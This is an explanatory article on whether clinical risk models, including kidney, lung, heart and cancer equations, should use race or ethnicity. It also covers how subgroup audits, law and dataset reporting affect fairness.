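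Poor family history data probably explain only part of the shift. Among participants who reported no family history, Black participants still had 38% higher odds of cancer than White participants, which Zink and colleagues attribute partly to differences in screening, access to care and environment. The results held when they added education, income and insurance to the model. But no statistical adjustment can recover an unrecorded family history. If a Black woman's mother had the disease but nobody recorded it, the model cannot distinguish her from a Black woman whose relatives were all healthy. Asking every patient properly about family history would help her more than adjustment.

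### Mixed results in a model of cancer recurrence

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) tested models that predict whether colorectal cancer will return after surgery. Doctors could use such a model to decide which patients need frequent scans. The data covered 4,230 patients of a large health care organisation in southern California.

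The model without race was well calibrated overall but not for Black patients. Its predictions for them were too close together, so it overestimated risk for low-risk patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. The calibration slope, which measures this and is ideally 1, was 1.51 for Black patients without race in the model and 1.09 with it.

The researchers also counted errors when the model flagged everyone with a risk of at least 5%:

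| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

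With race added, the model caught more recurrences in the three minority groups but also led to more unnecessary scans. For White patients, it caught fewer recurrences and led to fewer unnecessary scans. Some of these changes involve very few people. Only about 60 Asian or Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence, so the fall in the share missed from 10.0% to 1.6% means the model missed one of them instead of six.

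Khor and colleagues conclude that omitting race may lead to worse care for minorities, but their net benefit results give this less support. Net benefit weighs the recurrences a model detects against its false alarms. Adding race raised net benefit for Hispanic and for Asian or Pacific Islander patients but lowered it slightly for White patients, Black patients and all patients combined. For Hispanic patients, scanning everyone would have had a higher net benefit than using the model with or without race.

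Fitting a separate model to each group lowered the AUC in all four groups compared with the model without race. The drop was smallest for White patients, who made up more than half of the data. Manski assumes that the risks are known, but in practice they have to be estimated. With a few hundred patients per group, splitting the data further can add more error than information.

### The case against using the label

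The outcome in the training data may reflect unequal treatment, and the label then helps the model reproduce it. In the earlier diabetes example, 10% of each group had the disease, but a model with the label predicted 9% for group A and 6% for group B because doctors had missed more cases in group B. Without the label, and if no other input distinguished the groups, the model would predict 7.5% for both. This is closer to the true 10% for group B but further from it for group A.

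Manski answers this objection by quoting the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which Obermeyer co-wrote. It says that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs, so developers should concentrate on the target. In the diabetes example, the remedy is indeed to test people in both groups. Until that happens, though, including the category as an input makes the underestimate worse for the group that doctors have neglected.

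Hospital admission is a similar outcome, because it depends on a doctor's decision as well as the patient's illness. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared emergency department models with and without race as an input. It found that race was associated with differences in the predictions and warned that including it could lead to underestimates for certain groups. The study suggests that race may be more suitable for auditing a model than for making predictions.

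The harm also depends on how a clinic uses the prediction. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, built four models to predict who would stop treatment for opioid addiction early. Race was one of the influential predictors, and the models overestimated the chance that Black patients would drop out. This error would bring Black patients extra help if a clinic used the score to offer reminders and transport, but it would keep them out if the clinic reserved scarce places for people likely to stay. Wang and colleagues tried several corrections, which narrowed some gaps but often increased errors for other patients or reduced overall accuracy.

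A second objection is that doctors may take the label as evidence of a biological difference. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, argue that algorithms that use race in this way have led to inappropriate and harmful treatment. They recommend considering social and environmental causes, including racism, instead. There is some evidence that medical references encourage the biological reading. Wójcik cites a study of UpToDate, a reference many doctors consult, that found 93.3% of the documents examined treated race as biological. This finding doesn't show whether removing race from a formula would change what doctors believe.

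The label is also often wrong, especially for small groups. Researchers usually test models on people who chose their own category, but a hospital may run the same model on categories guessed by a receptionist. When the category is an input, an error changes the prediction for a particular patient, rather than distorting an average as it would in an audit. Were and colleagues suggest including race only when it can make a model fairer and developers clearly understand what it means in their data, but they warn that simply discarding it can sometimes do more harm.

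### Kidney function: one equation for everyone

Creatinine is a waste product that comes mainly from muscle, and healthy kidneys remove it from the blood. Laboratories use the blood creatinine level to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which indicates how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. A low eGFR suggests kidney disease.

An equation that researchers published in 2009, and that many American laboratories later adopted, multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that Black Americans had higher creatinine on average, which the developers put down to greater muscle mass. Wójcik notes that nobody has established the true cause. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race. For men with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre,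 the two equations are:

- 2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black
- 2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The new equation is not simply the old one without the multiplier, because its developers fitted it again to data from Black and non-Black people together. For three creatinine levels in a man aged 60, the equations give these results:

| Creatinine | 2009, Black | 2009, not Black | 2021, everyone |
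|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 68.7 | 59.3 | 62.9 |
| 1.4 | 62.8 | 54.2 | 57.5 |
| 3.5 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19.2 |

Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease if the eGFR stays below 60 for three months. Under the new equation, a Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 has an eGFR below 60, while a White man with 1.3 no longer does. In the United States, adults can start to collect waiting time for a kidney transplant at an eGFR of 20, so the new equation also lets a Black man with a creatinine of 3.5 start earlier.

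The change did not make the equation more accurate for everyone. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared both equations with direct measurements of kidney function:

| Typical error in eGFR | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation, multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | |
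| 2021 equation | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation's error is about the same size as before for Black patients, but in the opposite direction, and it is larger than before for everyone else. The equation therefore favours early diagnosis for Black patients and delays it for others. Khor and colleagues add that removing race from the estimate can make the racial gap in kidney failure look smaller than it is.

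Black patients on the transplant list have clearly gained. The US transplant network decided to give extra waiting time to those whose wait had started late because of equations with a race multiplier. By March 2024, more than 14,000 had received it, about two years each on average. Since the number of kidneys did not change, other patients had to wait longer. A lower eGFR can also be a disadvantage, because it may lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug that the patient needs, or prevent a healthy Black woman from donating a kidney to her brother.

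Better measurements can reduce this trade-off. Inker and colleagues found that equations that omit race and combine creatinine with cystatin C, another substance in the blood, were more accurate and had smaller differences between Black and other participants. Wójcik describes how American researchers made a formula for judging donated kidneys more accurate by replacing race with a genetic test.

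### Lung function: the same breath, a different diagnosis

In spirometry, a patient blows into a machine that measures how much air comes out. Software compares the result with the value predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For decades, it also predicted lower values for Black patients. In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published reference equations with separate versions for several ethnic groups. In 2022, it published a single version for everyone.

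Suppose the software predicts 4.0 litres for a White man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height, and both blow 2.9 litres. The White man has 73% of his predicted volume, and the Black man has 85%. If the clinic treats anything under 80% as abnormal, only the White man's result is abnormal. If the software uses 3.7 litres for both men, each has 78%, so the Black man also gets further tests.

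*Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effects of the new race-neutral equations across the United States. About 12.5 million people might have their breathing classified differently. Impairment in which the lungs hold too little air but the airways are not blocked would be identified 141% more often among Black people and 69% less often among White people. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans.

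Removing race from lung function equations changes who receives both the benefits and the penalties of being diagnosed with weaker lungs. For a Black patient, the diagnosis can bring treatment or compensation, but it can also disqualify them from firefighting or persuade a surgeon that they are too frail for a lung cancer operation.

The old and new equations were about equally good at predicting symptoms, new disease and death. This weakens the case for separate equations, since race did not help to identify who would become ill, but it does not show where the line between normal and abnormal should be. Lower average lung volume in a group may partly reflect polluted air or poor nutrition in childhood, in which case a lower standard for that group treats any resulting damage as normal.

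### Heart disease: QRISK3 and PREVENT

QRISK3 is a British model, published in 2017, that estimates the risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. General practices use it to decide who should be offered a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Its inputs include age, blood pressure, smoking, the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood and nine ethnic categories. The published equation multiplies the underlying rate of disease by a fixed number for each category. The table shows these numbers for men, and what they do to a man whose risk would be 8% if he were White:

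| Category in QRISK3 | Multiplier for men | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| White or not stated | 1.00 | 8.0% |
| Indian | 1.32 | 10.4% |
| Pakistani | 1.61 | 12.5% |
| Bangladeshi | 1.70 | 13.2% |
| Other Asian | 1.04 | 8.3% |
| Black Caribbean | 0.70 | 5.7% |
| Black African | 0.67 | 5.4% |
| Chinese | 0.66 | 5.4% |
| Other | 0.77 | 6.2% |

English guidance recommends offering a statin when predicted risk reaches 10%, so the Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi men would be offered one and the others would not. If the NHS removed ethnicity from the model, men in those three groups would probably lose the most, because their predicted risks would fall towards those of the White majority. More Black and Chinese men would be offered a statin, although the present model predicts a lower risk for them than for similar White men.

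QRISK3 groups patients whose ethnicity is not recorded with White patients, under "White or not stated", and this can affect their treatment. If a practice has not recorded that a patient is Pakistani, QRISK3 estimates his risk at 8.0% instead of 12.5%, and he is not offered preventive treatment. A man with a Pakistani father and a White mother has to be counted as "Other", which lowers his estimate to 6.2%, although his father's ethnic group has a raised risk.

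The low figure for Black African men may partly reflect the healthy migrant effect, since many of these patients were born abroad. If so, it could be too low for their sons who grew up in Britain. QRISK3 does not use a patient's place of birth as an input, so it cannot distinguish between the two groups.

QRISK3 and two related models, QDiabetes and QStroke, overestimate risk in UK Biobank, a study of about half a million volunteers. This is unsurprising because research volunteers tend to be healthier than average. Among the 405,855 participants eligible for QRISK3, the share of future patients whom the model missed differed by ethnicity, education, income and neighbourhood deprivation, but hardly by immigration status. The ethnic differences were reversed for QDiabetes, which was tested on 458,700 people. QStroke, tested on 490,471 people, also had unequal error rates.

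Unequal errors like these can occur even in a perfectly calibrated model, so they do not prove that the ethnic categories should be removed. Such a model flags more people in a high-risk group, and therefore tends to miss fewer of that group's future patients but raise more false alarms. Ethnicity and deprivation may have helped to keep the predictions consistent across groups. Measuring how much they helped would require comparing the models with versions that lack those inputs.

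The United States, by contrast, has moved towards leaving race out of heart risk models. Its main model from 2013, the Pooled Cohort Equations, had separate versions for Black and White people. In the guideline's example of a 55-year-old with healthy blood pressure and average cholesterol, the ten-year risk was 6.1% for a Black man and 5.3% for a White man, and 3.0% for a Black woman and 2.1% for a White woman. In 2023 the American Heart Association published PREVENT, which leaves out race, adds kidney function and optionally uses neighbourhood deprivation.

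PREVENT usually gives lower risk estimates. In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility...* (2024), Diao, Shi and colleagues estimated that, with the treatment thresholds unchanged, 14.3 million fewer Americans would take or qualify for statins. This could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. The change would affect a larger share of Black adults than of White adults.

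Removing race is only one cause of this drop, and probably not the main one. PREVENT also uses more recent data, from a period when fewer people had heart attacks, and predictions fell for White adults too. Guideline writers can offset the drop by lowering the treatment threshold. In 2025 they did so for some people with moderately high blood pressure, recommending drugs at a PREVENT risk of 7.5% instead of the 10% used with the older equations. A clinic that adopts the new equations but keeps an old threshold could leave patients untreated for a reason that has little to do with race.

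### Deleting the column does not make a model blind

A model can often recover the recorded category from other medical data. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to guess the recorded race or ethnicity of patients in American intensive care units from their heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. They compared 844 Black patients with 844 White patients of similar age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model had an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

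Pulse oximeter readings were the most useful for predicting a patient's race. Models that used them but not blood pressure reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 when arterial oxygen measurements replaced them. This fits the known error of pulse oximeters on dark skin. The typical oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, while their arterial measurements were almost the same. Blood pressure was also somewhat predictive, with an AUC of about 0.64, but how often staff took measurements was of little use.

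Medical images reveal much more about a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported AUCs for predicting race of 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT scans and 0.81 from mammograms. Radiologists cannot normally tell a patient's race from these images, and the researchers could not explain the result by body size, disease or breast density.

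A model that can recover race does not necessarily use it. Suppose doctors at a hospital have admitted Black patients less often than equally sick White patients, and a developer trains a model on those decisions without a race column. If the oximeter reading helps predict who was Black, it also helps predict whom the doctors sent home, and training will give it weight for that reason. If the doctors had treated both groups alike, the racial information in the reading would not help predict their decisions, and training would not lead the model to use it.

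A model may still need the category even when its other inputs carry some of the same information. Zink and colleagues' model without race still underestimated cancer risk for Black participants because its other inputs were poor substitutes. Removing the category can therefore leave a model that partly reproduces old discrimination but lacks the information to correct errors in the data.

Developers can also try to remove the traces of race from the data. Were and colleagues describe methods that adjust each variable until its distribution looks similar across racial groups, or that convert patients' data into a form that hides race. Both can destroy clinical information. An oximeter reading, for example, reflects the patient's oxygen level as well as skin colour. These methods also need the race column during development, so developers who lack it cannot use them.

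### What American law allows

Federal rules do not ban race as an input, but the 2024 rule under Section 1557 requires health programmes to identify tools that use it and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This duty, in section 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care...* explains that these include paper flowcharts for sorting emergency patients as well as software. An eGFR equation with a race multiplier would count.

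The duty in Section 92.210 was still in force in 2026. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the provisions that a federal court struck down in October 2025. Section 92.210 is not among them, and the other provisions remain in force, according to the notice.

The July 2026 change to the Title VI rules makes the legal position less clear for models that use race to help a disadvantaged group. According to LeadingAge, HHS deleted a provision that had allowed funded organisations to give special consideration to race so that their services reached groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital could have cited that provision to defend a cancer model that brings more Black patients in for screening. The deletion does not make such a model illegal, but HHS says it will continue to act against intentional discrimination, which is easier to allege against a model that uses race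 as an input than against one that leaves it out.

A model without race could still break the law by underestimating one group's risk. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* counts Section 1557 among the laws that also prohibit policies with unequal effects, and the July change applied only to Title VI. A hospital that drops race to avoid one legal risk should therefore check that it has not created another.

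### What EU law allows

Wójcik argues that race correction probably counts as direct discrimination under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, which covers health care. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. In principle, a good purpose does not justify it. Indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, is lawful if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

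Good intentions are no defence against a claim of direct discrimination. Wójcik relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Feryn*, a Belgian company director said he would not hire immigrants because his customers did not want them, and the court considered his motive irrelevant. *CHEZ* concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that hung meters six or seven metres above the ground in mainly Roma districts. The court held that this could be direct discrimination if ethnic origin had determined the decision. The company claimed that residents tampered with meters but offered no evidence, calling the tampering "common knowledge". Wójcik concludes that long-standing medical practice would not be enough to defend a race multiplier either.

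If a Black patient shows facts that suggest discrimination, such as a later diagnosis caused by the old eGFR equation, the hospital has to prove that it treated her equally. A White patient could bring a similar claim against a model that gives Black patients priority for screening.

The developer's best defence in that second case would be "positive action", which the directive permits to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. The developer would have to identify a specific disadvantage, show that the adjustment reduces it, and show that a less restrictive method would not work. A painkiller model that raises doses for Black patients, for example, would need evidence that doctors had given them too little because of their race. Such evidence is scarce in Europe, where most countries do not collect the data. The adjustment might also have to end once the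 disadvantage disappeared. When Wójcik wrote in 2023, the court had not ruled on positive action under this directive, so she based these requirements on cases about sex discrimination in employment.

Wójcik considers complex machine learning models safer than simple multipliers, because race interacts with many other inputs and does not decide the result alone. This distinction looks fragile, because an auditor can change only the race column and see whether the prediction changes, however complex the model is. If the court accepted the distinction, developers would have a reason to replace a multiplier that every doctor can see with a complex model in which few people could find the effect of race.

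## What does an audit by broad groups hide?

An audit by broad groups can miss that a model works badly for a smaller group within one of them. Suppose an auditor compares a model's sensitivity for White and Asian patients with a particular disease. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Patients with the disease | Flagged by the model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 840 | 0.84 |
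| Asian | 1,000 | 840 | 0.84 |
| Asian, larger subgroup | 800 | 720 | 0.90 |
| Asian, smaller subgroup | 200 | 120 | 0.60 |

The model misses 40% of cases in the smaller Asian subgroup, compared with 16% among White patients. The auditor finds no gap between White and Asian patients because the model's good results for the larger Asian subgroup offset those misses in the Asian average.

The result also depends on who lives near the hospital. If the two Asian subgroups were equally large, the same model would have a sensitivity of 0.75 for Asian patients, and the auditor would report a gap of nine percentage points.

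### Twenty-six groups in a Boston emergency department

In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) looked for this problem in the records of 418,000 visits to one Boston hospital's emergency department. Patients could choose a broad category, such as "Asian", or a more specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese".

| Broad group | Patients | Smaller groups |
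|---|---|---|
| White | 126,000 | Russian, Brazilian, Portuguese, Eastern European, other European |
| Black | 32,000 | Cape Verdean, African, Caribbean |
| Hispanic or Latino | 14,000 | Puerto Rican, Dominican, Guatemalan and seven others |
| Asian | 11,000 | Chinese, Indian, Southeast Asian, Korean |

Patients who gave only a broad category form one more group in each row, which makes 26 in total.

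The researchers tested five risk scores. Two of them, the National Early Warning Score and a score for the risk of cardiac arrest, were existing formulas based on age and vital signs. The other three were machine learning models that the researchers trained. They predicted whether a patient would be admitted to hospital (about 45% of visits), would die in hospital or need intensive care within 12 hours (6%), or would return to the emergency department within three days (3%).

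The researchers compared groups on the share of cases missed, the false positive rate, the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of flagged patients have the outcome as the threshold changes. With three outcomes, four broad groups and four measures, there were 48 comparisons for the trained models. In 34 of them, at least one smaller group differed significantly from its broad group.

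Movva and colleagues then compared how much performance varied between the broad groups and within them. For each outcome and measure, they calculated the standard deviation across the four broad groups and the average standard deviation across the smaller groups inside each one. Variation within broad groups was larger in nine of the 12 cases, sometimes more than twice as large.

Some of that variation could be noise, since results for small groups vary more by chance. The researchers checked this by shrinking the broad groups to the average size of the smaller ones, and got the same results in the same nine cases. This check is useful but probably incomplete, because some of the smaller groups are far below the average size (only 250 patients were Cuban) and the smallest groups have the noisiest results.

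### Why the smaller groups differ

Many of the differences arise because patients from some groups are admitted to hospital more often than others. Brazilian patients, whom the researchers counted as White, were admitted less often than White patients as a whole. The model flagged a smaller share of them, so it missed a larger share of those who were admitted and raised fewer false alarms. As with the heart disease models, error rates can differ in this way even if every predicted risk is accurate.

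The AUC is a better test here because it does not automatically rise or fall with the admission rate. At least one smaller group had a significantly different AUC in six of 12 comparisons, compared with 28 of 36 across the other three measures. The finding therefore still holds, but it is weaker than the headline suggests.

Movva and colleagues also found that the smaller groups differed in their illnesses and in how the same information related to their outcomes. For example, kidney failure was more common among Chinese patients than among other Asian patients, as was alcohol abuse among Korean patients. Nurses in the department rate the severity of each new patient's condition from 1 to 5. In three of the four broad groups, the link between that rating and the risk of death or intensive care varied between the smaller groups. Nurses may judge some groups' symptoms more accurately than others'.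 Adding a fixed correction for each group would not fix this, because it would not change how patients are ranked within the group.

A performance gap can also reflect which patients are in a group. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examines a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. The model performed substantially better for Black patients, who were less than 5% of the sample, than for White patients. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared Black and White patients with similar characteristics. A good result for a small group may therefore be weak evidence of how well the model would work for a typical member.

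### Do other audits find the same thing?

The Boston data come from one hospital, so they cannot show how a model performs for, say, Korean patients elsewhere. Two later studies tested PREVENT, the American heart risk equations that leave out race, on smaller groups. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* reports the C-index, which is close in meaning to the AUC, and mean calibration, which compares predicted with observed risk and is ideally 1:

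| Group | Patients | C-index | Mean calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.764 | 0.84 |
| Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.757 | 0.86 |
| All Asian | 110,855 | 0.773 | 1.18 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 0.806 | 1.29 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 0.760 | 1.06 |
| Japanese | 5,226 | 0.757 | 1.23 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 0.748 | 1.39 |
| South Asian | 9,793 | 0.761 | 1.08 |
| Southeast Asian | 5,197 | 0.755 | 1.04 |
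| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 0.738 | 1.23 |

Of the seven Asian groups, only Chinese patients clearly had a higher C-index than White patients. The other six had a C-index a little lower than that of White patients, by amounts that chance could explain. An audit by broad groups would hide this difference, because it would show only that the equations work slightly better on the C-index for Asian patients as a whole.

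The calibration figures are more worrying, ranging from 1.04 to 1.39 among the Asian groups. That spread is about as wide as the difference between all Asian patients and White patients. The figure for Pacific Islanders is below 1, but an auditor who used the old "Asian or Pacific Islander" category would not notice, because Asian patients outnumber Pacific Islanders by 14 to one. Few fairness researchers would have checked calibration, since Liu and colleagues found that only 14 of the 435 papers that compared groups did so.

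*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* is more reassuring. It covered more than 361,000 patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic. PREVENT's predictions of heart attack and stroke were well calibrated in nearly all the smaller groups, while the older Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk in all of them. A broad audit would have reached the same conclusion. The two studies used different patients, outcomes and measures of calibration, so both may be right. Splitting broad groups sometimes reveals a problem, and an auditor can't know beforehand whether it will.

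### White and non-White in Scotland

Some British auditors use even broader groups. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) examines SPARRA, a score that Public Health Scotland calculates every month for about 80% of the population. General practitioners use it to find patients who may need an emergency admission in the coming year. Although the study covered 4.3 million people, the researchers reduced ethnicity to "white" and "non-white" because some groups were small.

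In the audit, a larger share of the non-White people flagged by the score than of the White people flagged had no emergency admission. This does not show which non-White people the false alarms affect. A "non-White" group combines Bangladeshi and Chinese patients, for example, although QRISK3 estimates a much higher heart risk for Bangladeshi men than for similar Chinese men. If a score made errors in opposite directions for these two groups, the errors could cancel out in the combined result.

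The study's ethnicity labels also look wrong. They classify about 933,000 people as non-White, far more than the census records in all of Scotland. Thoma and colleagues say White people are over-represented in their data, but their figures suggest the opposite. The comparison is therefore too unreliable to show whether the score works equally well across ethnic groups.

### Finer labels for testing, but not always for training

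If broad groups hide problems, training a model on the finest labels available might make it fairer. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) tested this in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, using census survey data from California. Their models predicted whether people had a high income and whether they travelled more than 20 minutes to work, so the results may not carry over to medicine.

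The researchers took people from Asian and Pacific Islander groups and labelled them in three ways:

1. one group, "Asian Pacific Islander";
2. two groups, "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander";
3. more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian.

For each set of labels, the researchers trained an ordinary neural network and five methods designed to make predictions fairer. They always measured fairness by the largest difference in sensitivity between any two of the ten or more groups in the finest set of labels.

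The most detailed training labels did not always produce the smallest gap. For travel time, the smallest gap, 0.03, came from a method trained with only two groups. The researchers suggest that a model given many small groups may learn chance patterns in the data, and that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being combined. They recommend choosing the training labels by experiment but testing on the most detailed groups possible.

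This advice separates the choice of categories for training a model from the choice of categories for auditing it, which developers easily confuse. A hospital can train its model with a single "Asian" label, or no label at all, and still check the results for Hmong patients, as long as its data identify them as Hmong and a crosswalk hasn't merged them into "Asian".

### The cost of finer groups

Splitting a group leaves fewer cases in each part, and the estimates become less certain. For sensitivity, only the patients who have the disease count. If the model finds a share p of n cases, the usual 95% margin of error is:

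margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

At a sensitivity of 0.80, the margin of error is 0.025 with 1,000 cases and 0.12 with 40. With 40 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.92, a range that includes both poor and very good models. An auditor needs four times as many cases to halve the margin.

Real audits reach this limit quickly. The 250 Cuban patients in Boston made 779 visits, of which about 47 would have ended in death or intensive care at the average rate. The researchers could test a trained model only on the visits held out of its training. Even a broad group can be too small for a precise estimate. In Khor and colleagues' study of cancer recurrence, the model's AUC for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.79.

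More groups also mean more false alarms. An auditor who compares 26 groups on four measures and three outcomes makes 312 comparisons. Even if the model worked equally well for everyone, about 16 of those comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level. Movva and colleagues used the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. But with 312 comparisons, a gap then has to be almost twice as large to count as significant. For a group with 40 cases and an expected sensitivity of 0.80, the sensitivity would have to differ by about 0.24.

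A finding of "no significant difference" for a small group often means that the audit could not have detected one. An auditor needs about 290 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70, without any correction. If 5% of patients have the disease, that requires about 5,800 patients per group.

Reporting results for small groups can also make patients identifiable. Movva and colleagues left out any diagnosis that appeared fewer than ten times in a group. Hiding one number may not be enough, because readers can sometimes recover it by subtraction. If a hospital reports that its model missed 12 Asian patients and lists 11 of them under named subgroups, the remaining subgroup must have had one. This is a reason to limit what the hospital publishes, but its own staff can still run the detailed audit.

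### Borrowing information from similar groups

A hierarchical model offers a compromise between trusting a small group's own result and ignoring it. It moves each subgroup's estimate towards the average for the broad group, and moves it further when the subgroup is small:

estimate = w × subgroup's own result + (1 − w) × broad group's average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the subgroup's own result, and τ is how much the true results vary between subgroups, as a standard deviation. In the opening example, the average was 0.84 and the smaller subgroup's sensitivity was 0.60. The method would give these estimates:

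| Cases in the subgroup | If subgroups vary little (τ = 0.05) | If they vary more (τ = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

If the 0.60 was low partly by chance, the adjusted figure is more accurate. If the model really misses 40% of these patients, the adjustment hides some of the problem, and the smaller the group, the more it hides. The auditor also has to estimate τ from the data, which is difficult with only four or five subgroups.

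A hierarchical model relies on each subgroup being similar to the rest of its broad group. The Boston researchers counted Brazilians as White, so such a model would pull the result for Brazilians towards the White average, although they may have more in common with Colombian patients.

Wang and colleagues tested a related idea, that a model can learn about Black women from data on Black men and White women. This mostly worked for predicting who has public health insurance but seemed to work less well for travel time. An auditor has to check whether borrowing data from other groups is reasonable for each outcome. This check requires some data on the small group itself.

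*Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) used a hierarchical model to compare the physics scores of 19 Asian subgroups of American students with those of a single pooled Asian group. By the end of the course, 15 of the 19 differed from the pooled group with a probability above 95%. The method can clearly handle many subgroups, but the size of the differences is doubtful. The pooled data date from before 2022 and the detailed data from afterwards, so some of the gap may be a change over time.

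### Letting the data suggest the groups

Another approach is to search the data for patients for whom the model performs poorly, instead of starting from official categories. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* describes an algorithm that does this and defines each group by patient characteristics that a doctor can read.

One example in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) comes from a model that reads medical images. In one group, many patients had support devices and needed an interpreter. The model was right 89% of the time for this group, but its sensitivity was only 0.37. An audit by ethnicity might never have identified language as a possible factor.

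The search algorithm could not describe several of its groups and labelled them "unknown", which gives a hospital little to act on. A program that examines thousands of possible groups will also find some for which the model appears to perform poorly only by chance, so the auditor should confirm each one in new data. The method can be used alongside a list of ethnic groups but not in place of it, because a hospital may have a legal duty to check particular groups.

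### Leaving out "other" and multiracial patients

Auditors often drop the groups whose results would be hardest to interpret. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025), which analyses hospital admissions by race, omits "Native American" patients because there were too few and "Other" because the label was not specific enough. Both reasons are understandable, but the published results then cover only groups that are large enough and specifically labelled.

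The omitted patients may be the ones with the worst results. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* compares four models that predicted which of 112,077 patients would return to hospital after surgery for colorectal cancer. The researchers used the "four-fifths rule" from American employment law, which raises a warning if one group's rate of favourable predictions is less than about 80% of another's. The models passed for Black patients compared with White patients and failed only for "Other", which made up less than 6% of the patients. Without that group, all four models would have passed this test, although their AUCs and error rates also differed significantly between racial groups.

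*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* shows a similar pattern in a commercial model that warns staff when a patient is getting worse. The model's sensitivity for Black patients was 1.21 times that for White patients, but for American Indian or Alaska Native patients it was 0.64 times that for White patients. For patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity, sensitivity was 0.76 times that for the reference group. An audit limited to Black and White patients would have found only that sensitivity was higher for the minority group.

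Dropping multiracial patients also shrinks other groups, especially American Indians and Alaska Natives, many of whom tick more than one box.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of handling "Other" when training a model:

- **Keep it as a separate group.** This often worked best for predicting employment.
- **Move each person into the group of the most similar person in the data.** This sometimes worked better for predicting income, but it overrides the person's own answer.
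- **Leave the group out.** Two of the methods could then make no prediction at all for people in "Other", because they had never seen the label.

Keeping "Other" in an audit is better than dropping it, but a bad result for the group doesn't show which patients are affected. In the N3C database, most patients under "Other" were Hispanic, while at another hospital they might be Arab or Roma. To find out, an auditor needs the original codes or written answers.

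### What STANDING Together asks dataset makers to report

An auditor who downloads a dataset depends on what its makers wrote down. STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, has published 29 recommendations on this, 18 of them for the people who create datasets. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, explain that more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. The recommendations that bear most directly on ethnic categories are:

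| Topic | What the dataset's makers should report |
|---|---|
| Groups | Which groups the data contain, why the makers chose those categories, and which groups are missing |
| Source of the label | Whether patients chose it, someone else reported it, or a computer generated it |
| Merging | Which categories the makers combined, how and why, with the original categories if possible |
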